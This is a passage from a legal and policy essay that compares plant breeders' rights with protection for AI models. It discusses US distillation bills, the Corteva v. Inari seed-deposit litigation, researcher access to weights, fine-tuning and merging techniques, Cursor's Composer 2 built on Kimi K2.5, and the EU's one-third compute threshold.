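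Neither text gives the lab a right to sue or collect damages. The government would decide whom to punish, and the lab could license the restricted activity only by changing its terms.

### Training within "a permitted exception"

The BLADE Act excludes some training from its definition of an attack. Training that complies with the owner's terms is lawful, and so is training "otherwise conducted within a permitted exception or the express authorization of the owner". The bill does not explain what a permitted exception is.

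The phrase could mean an exception that the owner allows, such as a programme for academic researchers, or an exception in law. The word "otherwise" supports the wider reading. Training under the owner's own exception would already comply with the owner's terms, so the phrase would add very little if it covered only such exceptions. But the bill's opening statement of policy describes training as legitimate when it follows the owner's terms, and mentions no other source of permission.

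The phrase would matter a good deal if Congress ever passed a breeders' exemption for AI models. On the wider reading, a foreign developer who relied on the exemption would be safe from sanctions without any change to the BLADE Act. On the narrower reading, the developer could do what the exemption allows and still end up on the Entity List because the lab's terms prohibited the use. The House text contains the same ambiguous phrase.

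### Private terms and public wrongs

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, supports H.R. 8283 but objects to this part of it. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies, change often, and forbid much that poses little or no risk to security. "Federal sanctions should not hinge on violating a company's terms of service", she writes. She would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names, since much of that evidence would come from the labs.

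Her objection is convincing. A lab could make a foreign customer's conduct sanctionable simply by rewording its terms, without any vote in Congress. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), when it refused to read the law against hacking as making criminals of people who merely broke the rules on how they could use a computer.

Supporters of the bill can answer that the breached term must specifically prohibit this use, so the customer has fair warning, and that the government must still show that the purpose was to build or improve another model. They can add that a law limited to fraud would miss a state-backed company that opened and paid for accounts in a friendly country without deception. That may be true, but it is an argument for Congress to write its own prohibition. In plant law, legislators list the acts that need consent, and a breeder cannot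 add to that list by printing a term on the seed packet and then ask the government to punish anyone who ignores it.

A third bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is more cautious. Representatives Harrigan and Whitesides announced it in October 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing around open models. Engineers and officials would then draw that line, rather than each lab's lawyers, although nobody would have to follow it.

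The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283 on 22 April 2026, a week after its introduction. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and expected its sanctions to affect very few people. The bill then seems to have stalled. On 15 November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Senator Hagerty and three colleagues introduced the BLADE Act on 5 August, and it does not appear to have become law either. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

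### Secrecy and contract in place of a registered right

The owner of a closed model currently relies on secrecy to protect the weights and on contract to protect the outputs. The owner of an open-weight model has the licence and perhaps a copyright of doubtful validity. China's courts offer some additional protection against direct copying.

Unlike a breeder seeking a registered right, a lab does not have to show that its model is new, and competitors have no register in which to look up what it owns. Neither a secret nor a clause in the terms of service has an expiry date, so a lab could in principle keep a model from its competitors for longer than the 30 years that a British breeder can hold rights in a potato variety.

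The lab's protection is also much easier to lose. A breeder whose seed is stolen can still enforce her right in the variety against everyone who grows it for sale, including people who bought the seed in good faith, but if a lab's weights leak, it may within weeks have nothing to enforce except a contract with whoever leaked them.

A legislature that wanted to copy the breeders' exemption would have no single right to which it could attach the exemption. An exception to copyright would have no effect if copyright does not cover weights. An exception to trade secret law would add little for a customer who is already free to study what she lawfully receives. Most developers are stopped from building on a model by a clause they accepted when they opened their accounts, so the exemption would have to override that clause.

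## Permission to use a model and access to it

Even if a legislature created an exemption for follow-on models and barred labs from removing it by contract, the exemption would not require the owner of a closed model to hand over its weights.

The breeders' exemption has the same limit. It excuses acts that would otherwise infringe, and it puts nobody under a duty to supply seed.

### How breeders obtain protected varieties

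Breeders seldom notice this limit because seed companies make their money by selling seed, and a breeder needs only a bag from a merchant to start work.

In the United States, plant variety law lets a breeder breed from a protected variety but gives her no right to its seed, so it does little to help her if the seed is not on sale. An applicant for a certificate must deposit viable seed in a public repository, but, as Judge John Murphy (2024) points out in *Corteva Agriscience LLC v. Inari Agriculture, Inc*, the public cannot obtain it until the certificate expires. Under US patent law, the public can get seed earlier. Words alone may not enable a skilled reader to reproduce a plant, so a patent applicant can deposit seed to complete the description, and the public can order samples once the patent issues. However, patent law does not give breeders the freedom to breed from those samples.

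Companies can also attach conditions to the seed they sell. Corteva, one of the world's largest seed companies, requires its customers to accept licences that prohibit breeding and research, both of which the US research exemption protects. It does not sell the inbred parents of its hybrids.

A subscriber to a closed model has less to work with than a breeder who has bought seed, because the breeder can grow the plant from the seed, while the subscriber cannot recover the model from its answers.

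### Inari's purchases from the depository

The dispute between Corteva and Inari tested how far access to protected material carries permission to use it. Inari edits the genes of crops such as maize and soybean. Corteva had deposited seed for its patent applications with the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a nonprofit depository. Inari obtained Corteva's seed from ATCC more than 200 times under material transfer agreements, which set the terms on which a depository releases samples.

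The 2019 agreement allowed Inari's Belgian company to use the seed and its progeny only for research in its own investigator's laboratory. It prohibited "any Commercial Use" without ATCC's written consent and defined the term to include almost any transfer or use for financial gain. A replacement agreement in 2022 had similar restrictions.

According to Corteva's complaint, the purchases began in May 2020. A consulting firm in Massachusetts received the seed, arranged the plant-health checks needed for export and sent it to Belgium, where US patents do not apply and Inari multiplied and edited it. In 2021 Inari told Corteva that it had developed modified versions of two of Corteva's "events", each a particular gene inserted at a particular place in a plant's chromosomes, and was planning a product launch. One of the two events made maize resistant to insects. Inari offered not to sell maize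 containing the events without a licence if Corteva would collaborate on Inari's soybean products.

Corteva declined, and sued in September 2023. In a press release that Murphy quoted in a ruling of 10 August 2026, Corteva accused Inari of making "slight genetic modifications" to its traits and seeking US patents on the results.

Inari denied wrongdoing. In *Setting the Record Straight on the Corteva Litigation* (2026), the company said it had bought every sample lawfully through a public system and had not sold any product containing the disputed technology. It added that Corteva had itself bought and analysed thousands of competitors' deposits over the past decade.

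Inari's main legal argument relied on a Patent Office rule, 37 C.F.R. 1.808. Under the rule, all restrictions that the depositor has imposed on the material's public availability must be irrevocably removed once a patent issues. Inari argued that ATCC therefore could not restrict what buyers did with the seed.

### The Justice Department's position

The Antitrust Division of the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* in May 2026 because it was worried about competition. The statement cites government estimates that four companies held 84% of the US maize seed market in 2020, and that Bayer and Corteva controlled 85% of the intellectual property in maize.

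The department described a patent as a bargain in which the inventor gives the public a full description of the invention in exchange for a temporary exclusive right. Reading an ordinary patent does not infringe it, but to "read" a seed, a scientist has to obtain it and probably sequence its DNA. The department argued that when the description depends on a deposit, ordering and sequencing the material cannot infringe the patent. It also objected to patent owners or depositories using contracts to extend a patent's boundary.

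It took no position on anything Inari had done beyond reading. It accepted that other uses of a deposit could infringe, such as growing the patented plant commercially in the United States before the patent expired.

### The line between reading and exploiting

Murphy heard argument on 29 May. As Ritti and Vasant (2026), in *US judge probes line between access, exploitation in biotech patent row*, report, he repeatedly asked whether access to a deposit included exporting and propagating it. The two companies and the government were able to agree on four principles, which Murphy (2026), in *Corteva Agriscience LLC v. Inari Agriculture, Inc*, set out in his ruling of 21 August:

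1. A patent applicant may deposit biological material but does not have to.
2. The deposit may or may not be necessary to describe the invention adequately. Usually nobody settles this until someone challenges a particular patent claim for inadequate disclosure.
3. If the deposit is necessary, the public must be able to obtain it and learn from it whatever the patent has to disclose. This is "reading", and what it involves depends on the technology, the claim and the disclosure in dispute.
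4. Reading is privileged. Contract and patent law govern anything else that people do with the material.

Murphy then rejected Inari's argument about the Patent Office rule. He reasoned that the rule guarantees that the public can get the seed but contains nothing about commercial use or transfer, so ATCC's restrictions did not conflict with it. Corteva had never disputed the right to read, so he called Inari's reliance on that right a "critical misdirection".

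His interpretation fits the wording of the rule but leaves breeders unsure what they may do. MLex (2026) suggests that sequencing may be enough to understand one deposited invention, while a scientist may have to grow another. A company that guesses wrong could face a claim for breach of contract as well as patent infringement.

The ruling also gives contracts more force than the Justice Department seemed to want. A US patent generally does not stop anyone from editing a plant in Belgium, but a promise not to use the seed commercially can apply there. To hold Inari to that promise, Corteva had to show that it could enforce Inari's agreement with ATCC, and Murphy found no real dispute that it could.

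It was unclear whether a buyer's intentions mattered. In *The Checkbox That Could Break the Patent Bargain* (Kilgour), a former patent litigator recounts that the judge asked what would follow if Inari had lied on the order form, or had told the truth and later changed its mind. Corteva answered that intent at the time of purchase was what counted, while Inari considered intent irrelevant.

### The trial and the settlement

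Murphy left a jury to decide what Inari had done with the seed, whether that went beyond reading, and whether it breached the agreements. Inari had also asked him to rule before trial that it had not infringed, but he refused on all of the US patent claims, according to MLex's *Inari must face trimmed US patent claims from Corteva, judge rules*.

The case settled before the jury reached a verdict. Law360's *Seed Patent Fight Settles 3 Days Into Trial* describes a September trial over three patents and the alleged misappropriation of seed samples. Martin (2026) reports in *Seed Innovation Case Ends with Settlement* that Inari agreed to destroy the Corteva-linked material it had obtained from depositories, along with related material it had developed from those deposits. The settlement also provides for the transfer of intellectual property in the edited versions of Corteva's events, and the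 companies will negotiate over certain licences. The remaining terms are confidential.

These terms are much harsher than the rule on essentially derived varieties, under which a breeder needs consent to sell her variety but can keep it and hold her own right in it. However, two companies agreed to these terms in the middle of a trial, so they do not establish what the law would have required.

The plant variety claims drew less attention as the case went on. By 2024 Corteva was asserting 230 certificates, and it accused Inari of infringing them by delivering, shipping and exporting the seed. The US plant variety statute lists such acts as infringements, whereas patent law generally does not prohibit merely acquiring and moving seed. Murphy refused to dismiss the claims in 2024, holding that Corteva had not given up its plant variety rights when it deposited the same seed for its patents.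 In August 2026 Murphy rejected Inari's argument that the varieties were not distinct. Inari's expert had criticised how Corteva demonstrated distinctness in its applications, but had not shown that any variety was indistinguishable from a known one.

Law360's description of the trial does not mention the certificates, and no reported ruling in the case appears to decide whether the research exemption protected Inari. The Justice Department mentioned that exemption only in a footnote.

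The question would have been difficult because the exemption covers the "use and reproduction" of a variety for breeding, while Corteva complained of shipping and export. Inari could have argued that a breeder has to receive seed before she can use it, so the exemption must cover moving it to her greenhouse. Corteva could have replied that Congress listed shipping and export separately and exempted neither. An AI exemption could have the same gap if it permitted training on a model's weights without expressly permitting copying them to the computers used for training.

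### The secret parents of hybrid maize

Inari could order Corteva's seed because Corteva had sought patents and deposited samples. An owner who relies on secrecy can avoid this, and hybrid maize suits secrecy well because a company can sell the offspring and keep the parents.

In the 1980s Pioneer Hi-Bred sued Holden Foundation Seeds, which supplied inbred maize parent lines to other seed companies. Pioneer claimed that Holden had developed several lines from Pioneer's secret parent lines. Holden said they came from its own breeding material. In *Pioneer Hi-Bred International v. Holden Foundation Seeds* (1994), the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld an award to Pioneer of about $46.7 million. The court treated the genetic make-up of the parent lines as a trade secret and found that Pioneer had taken reasonable care to protect it, even though maize grows in open fields.

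Pioneer sold hybrids made from these lines, but a rival who grew a hybrid and let it pollinate itself would have a negligible chance of recovering either parent intact, because the genes are reshuffled. A few seeds of a parent line can end up in a bag of hybrid seed, because some plants in the production field pollinate themselves. A patient rival might therefore find the line lawfully, but this possibility did not help Holden, which had not shown that it obtained its material that way.

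A lab uses a closed model's weights to produce the answers it sells but never sells the weights, much as a breeder uses parent lines to produce hybrid seed but never sells the parents. On the reasoning in *Holden*, a lab does not lose its trade secret in the weights by selling answers. A company caught with a copy could not defend itself by arguing that somebody might have reconstructed the weights from those answers.

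The case is much less useful to labs against their own customers. Holden's lines came from Pioneer's parent lines, which Pioneer had not sold, so the court did not have to consider a rival that bought the hybrid openly and bred from it. A developer who trains a model on answers she has paid for is closer to that rival.

### Querying a model to understand it or to build another

Suppose a researcher sends a medical chatbot 10,000 questions to find out how often it gives dangerous advice. This closely resembles reading a deposit, because she uses the model only to learn about it and publishes her findings without offering a competing chatbot.

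The legal reason for protecting the researcher is weaker, however. US patent law protects reading because the owner promised disclosure in return for an exclusive right. A lab that relies on secrecy has received no such right and promised no disclosure, so she cannot accuse it of breaking the patent bargain if it closes her account. She might have a better argument in Europe if courts treated the model as a computer program under the Software Directive. A legislature could also give labs a new right on the condition that they let outsiders test their models.

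It is disputed whether a developer can use the same 10,000 answers to build a rival chatbot. Labs can cite Murphy's fourth principle, which leaves everything beyond reading to contract and patent law, and their terms usually forbid this use. Developers can reply that Corteva had patents as well as a contract, but a lab may own nothing in its model's answers. They can add that Inari worked on the seed itself and kept most of what was in it, while a model trained on answers doesn't have to contain any of the original weights.

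The developer seems to have the stronger position on property, but the lab has the advantage on contract, at least against its own customers. *Corteva* is a trial judge's ruling on seed deposits, so it would not bind a court hearing a dispute about AI.

A company's purpose can also change after the model has answered its queries. A company might test a rival's model in March to decide whether to buy it, keep the answers, and train its own model on them in October. On Corteva's view of intent, the honest purpose in March could protect the company. If intent is irrelevant, a court would look only at what the company did with the answers. A statute that permitted study and restricted product development would have to settle whether intent matters, since the same answers can serve both purposes.

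### Open release

Publishing a model's weights is the closest thing to putting seed on sale, and the lab cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. An exemption could be useful here because a developer who wants to build on the model would already have the weights, and the law would only need to override any licence terms that stopped her.

Open releases often omit the training data and some of the training code. Developers can still build on the model, just as a breeder can use a rival's wheat variety without the rival's field notes, but the omissions limit what researchers can learn about how the model came to behave as it does.

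If an exemption applied only to open-weight models, a lab that disliked it could keep its next model closed. Seed companies have a similar option with hybrids, but they can't breed profitable hybrids of every crop, whereas a lab can keep any model behind an interface. The exemption might therefore reduce the number of published models, even as it widened the freedom to build on them.

### Supervised research access

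A lab could let approved researchers work with a model's weights on the lab's own computers and check what they take away. The researchers could then study the model more fully than a customer who can only send it questions. For example, they could record its internal calculations while it answers, or alter part of the network to see what changes.

The EU already imposes a broadly similar legal duty in another field. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act of 2022, vetted researchers can obtain data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure.

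A similar duty for AI models would help science and public oversight, but would do little for companies that want to build products. The breeders' exemption is valuable largely because it covers competitors as well as university breeders. If competitors were given supervised access to a model, the lab would be inspecting its rivals' experiments, so an independent body would probably have to supervise instead.

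The supervision also has to be real. Meta's first LLaMA weights leaked after approved researchers received copies. Researchers have far fewer opportunities to leak weights when they run their experiments on a machine someone else controls.

### A compulsory deposit of weights

A legislature could go further and require labs to deposit their weights with a public body, as patent applicants deposit seed. It would first have to decide what to give the labs in return. Inventors disclose their inventions in exchange for patents, but labs now protect their closed models without disclosing anything. If the deposit were only a condition of a new, optional right, a lab satisfied with secrecy could forgo the right and keep its weights private.

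The timing of public access to a deposit would matter more for AI models than it does for plants. Under the US plant variety system, the public gets the deposited seed only when the certificate expires, typically after 20 years. An old wheat variety may still be useful for breeding by then, but a language model is out of date within a few years, so a model released after two decades would have mainly historical interest. If the model were released immediately, the lab would be giving competitors its most expensive asset while still trying to recover the cost.

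European patent practice offers a compromise. Under Rule 33 of the European Patent Convention's Implementing Regulations, anyone who wants a deposited sample must normally promise to use it only for experiments and not to pass it on while the patent lasts. Until the patent is granted, the applicant can insist that samples go only to an independent expert. A depository for AI models could similarly let experts test the weights on its secure machines and release only the results.

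That would work for studying a model but not for building on its weights. A fine-tuned model usually contains nearly everything in the original, so a depository that let a developer take her finished model away would in effect release the original too. If the depository kept her model on its own machines, it would have to run a commercial service for her customers. The breeders' exemption avoids this problem because the breeder buys seed that a rival has already put on the market.

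The security objection is even more serious. Corteva's deposit for its insect-resistant maize contained at least 2,500 seeds, and someone who misused a sample would need land and several growing seasons to grow much from it. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model the same day, copy it without limit and train away its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or weapons. The settlement required Inari to destroy seed, but no court could be confident that every copy of a leaked file had been deleted.

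A depository holding the weights of many labs would also attract capable attackers, including foreign governments. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a lab to steal its weights. A second copy in a public institution would give attackers another place to try these methods.

Supporters of a deposit could exclude the most capable models, or delay access to a model until newer ones had surpassed it. Either limit would reduce the danger, though an old model can still be dangerous if nobody has fixed the weaknesses it can be used to exploit. Supporters could also start with models that labs had published and later withdrawn, where a deposit would preserve access at little extra risk. For the most capable closed models, the security objection seems to rule out any scheme that hands out copies.

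## Fine-tuning and other changes to weights

The plant rules fit changes to an open-weight model better than they fit anything a customer can do with a closed one, because the developer making the changes has access to the whole model. But the delegates who drafted the 1991 rules had in mind organisms that inherit whole genes. A developer can change every weight in a model slightly, or change none of them and still sell something new.

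### What each technique does to the weights

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. To answer a question, the computer turns the text into lists of numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in every matrix. If W is one of the original matrices, the fine-tuned version is W + ΔW, where ΔW is a matrix of the same size that holds the change to each weight. Each fine-tuned version takes as much storage as the original. A copy of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, filled 350 gigabytes, so 100 fine-tuned versions would have filled 35 terabytes.

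Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which is now a common way to make an adapter. The developer freezes W and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product supplies the change:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67,108,864 weights. In a rank-16 adapter, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Each contains 131,072 numbers, so the adapter adds 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% of the number in W. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so the adapter can adjust every weight in W, though not independently of the others.

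B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first. Training then moves the model away from its original behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that their adapters performed about as well as full fine-tuning, or better, on GPT-3 and several smaller models. Their GPT-3 adapter was 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth the size of the full model. The same formula appears in *BaLoRA*, a 2026 variant. A developer can distribute B and A as a separate file, or add BA to W once and distribute the resulting matrix, which runs as fast as the original.

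Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. Pruning removes weights, or whole rows and layers, that contribute little to the model's answers. Developers often follow it with some retraining to recover lost quality.

If two models are fine-tuned from the same original weights W, giving W + ΔW₁ and W + ΔW₂, their average is W + ½(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂), which keeps all of W and halves each change. Averaging two unrelated models usually produces nonsense, because each network has learned its own internal arrangement, and row 5 of a weight matrix in one may have the same function as row 900 in the other. Developers can try to line up the rows before averaging, or stack layers from one model on layers from the other and retrain the result.

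Long continued training repeats the original lab's training procedure on a large amount of new text. It can use trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), while a fine-tuning run may use millions or billions.

### Models with a single parent

In its 2023 notes, UPOV treats every variety with a single parent as predominantly derived from that parent. Fine-tuned, pruned and quantised models all have one parent, as does a model with an adapter merged into it. If a statute followed the notes, developers could make any of these models without the original owner's consent but would almost always need it to sell them. To avoid needing consent, they would have to argue that the new model had not retained the original's essential characteristics, as the makers of the Tang Gold mandarin successfully did in England.

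If a hospital fine-tunes a general model on radiology reports, the new model is distinct if it reads scans noticeably better than the original. It keeps the original's command of language and general knowledge, and the differences come from the fine-tuning, so it would be an essentially derived model on almost any interpretation of the plant test.

The hospital might need consent even if it never sold the model, because the plant right covers reproduction for any purpose and the exemption is limited to reproduction for breeding. Installing the finished model on 50 machines would not count as development. An AI statute would have to specify whether a company can use an essentially derived model internally, since many companies fine-tune models only for their own staff.

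A quantised copy is likely to fail the distinctness requirement. If it gives practically the same answers as the original, the two are not clearly distinguishable, and the owner of the original would control the copy's sale under the separate rule for such varieties. Oddly, the more the compression damages the model, the easier it is to argue that the result is a different one. The exemption might not even cover making the copy, since compressing a rival's model to run it more cheaply produces another copy, not an "other" variety, and is closer to multiplying seed than to breeding.

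Light pruning would probably fall under the same rule. If a developer removes half the weights and retrains the rest until the model is fast enough for a phone, its speed and size might well make it distinct, but it would still have a single parent model.

Developers often fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned, so the limit on chains of dependency would matter a good deal. If a start-up fine-tuned the hospital's model further and the result was still essentially derived from the original, the start-up would need consent from the original lab but not from the hospital. Developers would not have to trace and pay every contributor in a long chain. But the hospital could not charge the start-up for building on its work, even if it had paid radiologists to label thousands of scans.

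UPOV explains that an essentially derived variety can never become an initial variety, even if its parent is unprotected. Under the same rule, a company that spent heavily on fine-tuning an unprotected model could stop others from copying its version, but not from selling models essentially derived from it. Companies that build on free models might object to this more strongly than the labs that publish those models.

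### Merged models as crosses

A merge of two models fine-tuned from the same original, W, has two parents but still contains all of W. It is therefore in much the same position as a model with one parent, and the owner of W would have the claim.

A merge of two unrelated models is closer to a cross between two wheat varieties. If each model contributes about half, neither is the predominant source, and the developer could sell the merged model without either owner's consent. An uneven merge would be closer to repeated backcrossing, which can leave a variety predominantly derived from one parent. Each backcross halves the other parent's expected share, from 50% after the first cross to about 6% after three backcrosses. A developer can get roughly the same proportions in one step by weighting the two models 94% and 6%.

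UPOV suggests that each crop might have its own threshold of genetic similarity for such cases. A threshold for merged models would be easy to evade, because a developer can choose exactly how much weight each model gets, while a breeder has much less control over what her plants inherit. If the threshold were 80%, the developer could give the protected model a weight of 79%.

Another reason to let breeders cross protected varieties freely is that they must then spend years selecting among the offspring. A developer, by contrast, can average two sets of weights in minutes. If the merged model worked well without further training, she would have combined two expensive products with hardly any effort, and neither owner could object. Unrelated models are hard to merge, which limits this risk for now. A legislature that expected the technique to improve might require substantial further development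 before a merged model could be sold freely.

### Adapters and products that depend on another model

Hu and colleagues note that running an adapted GPT-3 from a separate adapter file still requires the full 350 gigabytes of the original model. Hybrid maize similarly depends on its parent lines, so the repeated-use rule seems the natural one to apply.

The rule's wording fits adapters less well than the idea behind it does. The 1991 Act covers varieties whose "production" requires repeated use of the protected variety. A seed company has to use the parent line for every batch of hybrid seed, but a developer can copy an adapter file without using the original model again. The customer needs the original model each time she runs the adapter. Read literally, the rule might not apply to the developer at all.

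The purpose of the repeated-use rule supports the same conclusion if the customer already has her own lawful copy. Unlike the owner of a parent line, the owner of a model loses little when somebody sells an adapter for it, and may even gain customers. But the reason for the rule applies in full if the seller also supplies the original model, or runs both on her own servers and charges for the answers, because she is then exploiting the original commercially for as long as the service lasts.

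The rule would no longer apply once a developer merged the adapter into the weights. She could copy the merged weights, W′, indefinitely without going back to W, just as a breeder can multiply a new wheat that breeds true. But W′ contains nearly everything in W, so she would need consent on a different ground, that the model was essentially derived. Merging the adapter would therefore change which rule applied, even though the fine-tuning was the same.

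Developers can also distribute a full fine-tune separately from the base model, by releasing only the changes to the weights, ΔW. The Vicuna team did this in 2023 because Meta's licence did not let them pass on LLaMA's weights. Users had to obtain LLaMA themselves and add the changes. A statute that regulated only the sale of complete models would encourage other developers to do the same.

Many products change no weights. An app for lawyers might add instructions and a few relevant cases to each question, send everything to a closed model and display the reply. The app needs the protected model for every answer, so it is an even clearer case of repeated use than an adapter. In practice, its maker already has consent and pays for each call. Under the rule, the exemption would give the maker no right to keep using the model if the lab closed the account. The same is true of customers who fine-tune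 a closed model through the lab's own interface, because the lab usually keeps the new weights on its servers.

A developer who called a protected model only while testing her own product would be in a better position, because the repeated-use rule does not restrict use during development.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the company presented it as evidence of serious AI research and left out that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. Within hours a developer who posts as Fynn intercepted the tool's traffic and found the model's identifier in plain text. Recording Law's *What Model Is Cursor's Composer 2.0?* (2026) gives the identifier as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast".

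Cursor had good commercial reasons to want its own model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) notes that the company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which leaves it little room to set its prices.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, soon confirmed the connection. He said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from Kimi and the rest from Cursor's own training, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and confirmed that the two companies had an authorised commercial partnership, according to TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot*.

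The dispute was therefore more about disclosure than permission. Recording Law says Moonshot employees confirmed the model's origin in posts they later deleted, and that Kimi's modified MIT licence requires products to display the name "Kimi K2.5". The site is a weak source for the deleted posts, and the partnership may have settled any question about displaying the name. Cursor identified Kimi K2.5 as its starting point in a technical report later that month. It then used Kimi's weights again for Composer 2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes.

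Plant law would not have resolved this complaint. UPOV says that an essentially derived variety must have a different name from its initial variety, so that buyers can tell them apart. The notes do not require the seller to tell buyers which variety it came from. Some AI licences go the other way and make the developer advertise the original, as Meta's licence for Llama 4 does. If a statute required consent to sell essentially derived models, it would probably need a disclosure rule as well. An owner cannot ask for payment if she does not know that anyone has used her model, and most developers would remember to hide the identifier. (Tests of ancestry might then be the owner's only evidence.)

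### Whether enough training makes a new model

A developer like Cursor could object that a model with one parent need not be a minor variation on it. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which has just over a trillion weights. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued the model's training on a large collection of mostly computer code, then used reinforcement learning. The model attempted realistic programming tasks, an automated system scored its solutions, and training then adjusted the weights to make better solutions more likely. This could change all the weights, not just an adapter.

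The gains varied widely between tests. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of real software problems in several programming languages, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7 when Cursor ran both models. But Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi on that test, which leaves almost no gain. Cursor also calls the two models' performance on it similar.

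The large gain on CursorBench partly reflects how well Composer 2 fits Cursor's product, since Cursor trained the model in the same software it used for the test. The gain still matters, just as it matters when a plant variety does well in the particular soil and climate that breeders selected it for.

Moonshot could reply that these abilities were already latent in Kimi. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. One test is to let a model attempt each problem several times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only improved the model's choices, its average score would rise but its best-of-several score would not. Cursor found that both rose during reinforcement learning. This is decent evidence that training extended what the model could do, although it comes from one company's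 work on programming tasks.

Whether Cursor would need consent depends on which version of the plant test a legislature copied. In Australia, an important new feature takes a variety outside the rule, and a 25-point gain on a test of real programming work would probably qualify as one. On the broadest reading of UPOV's 2023 notes, the improvement wouldn't matter, because it resulted from the act of derivation.

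On Mr Justice Mellor's reading in the mandarin case, a derived variety may gain essential characteristics but not lose any. Applied to AI, this would produce a stranger result, because developers would have more freedom to sell a model they had damaged than one they had only improved. If Composer 2 became better at programming and kept Kimi's other abilities, Cursor would need consent. If the specialised training had ruined Kimi's ability to translate or write essays, Cursor could argue that an essential characteristic was gone and that it needed no consent. Someone who trained away a model's refusal to help with cyberattacks could make the same argument, which is a good reason not to copy this reading for AI.

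There is also no agreed way to decide which of a model's characteristics are essential. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) concluded that there is no "objective and meaningful choice" of threshold at which regulators should treat a modified model as a new one, and they leave that choice to policymakers. They suggest comparing two models' abilities across many areas, or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal differences that overall scores hide, because two models may get the same number of questions right but not the same questions.

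A court would also have difficulty deciding which differences mattered. Mellor could look at what citrus growers needed and what seeds cost them. But Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that general-purpose models have no intended purpose, and the same model may serve programmers, translators and schoolchildren. A characteristic essential to one group may be irrelevant to another.

The single-parent rule avoids these difficulties only because UPOV could assume that a mutant or gene-edited plant keeps almost the whole genome of its parent. That assumption can fail for models. If a developer started from a rival's weights and trained for ten times as long as the rival did, the starting point might make little difference to the result, yet the model would still have one parent. Counting unchanged weights would not help, since a light fine-tune can alter every weight slightly, while heavy pruning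 can remove many weights and leave the rest unchanged. A fairer rule for long continued training would consider how much of the finished model's value came from the original. That is hard to measure directly, but the computation each developer contributed is a rough substitute.

### The EU's one-third threshold

The European Union already uses computation in this way, but for a different purpose. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider, which the Act does not specify.

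Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The European Commission (2025) treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For large language models of the usual dense design, it estimates training computation as C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens.

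Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all its weights on 1 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/15,000 as many. The ratio depends only on the number of tokens because the number of weights is the same in both calculations. The modifier would reach the threshold at 5 trillion tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

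The threshold can be much lower if she does not know how much computation the original took and cannot estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission then sets it at a third of 10²³ operations. If the model has 70 billion weights, she would reach that after about 79 billion tokens, roughly a sixtieth of the amount in the first calculation. Labs that publish how much computation their training runs took can therefore let others train their models further before reaching the threshold.

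The European Commission reasons that a modification above the threshold is likely to involve a lot of new data and change the model in ways the original provider could not foresee. It acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large. Composer 2 seems to be one of them. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot, which is nine times the threshold. The Decoder reports his figure as a share of pretraining only, but even then Cursor would be well above the one-third threshold.

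A modifier who becomes a provider takes on duties only for the modification, so she documents her changes and new training data but not the rest of the model. Plant law does not separate out the second breeder's contribution in this way. The owner of the initial variety can refuse consent to the sale of the whole derived variety, however much of its value the second breeder added.

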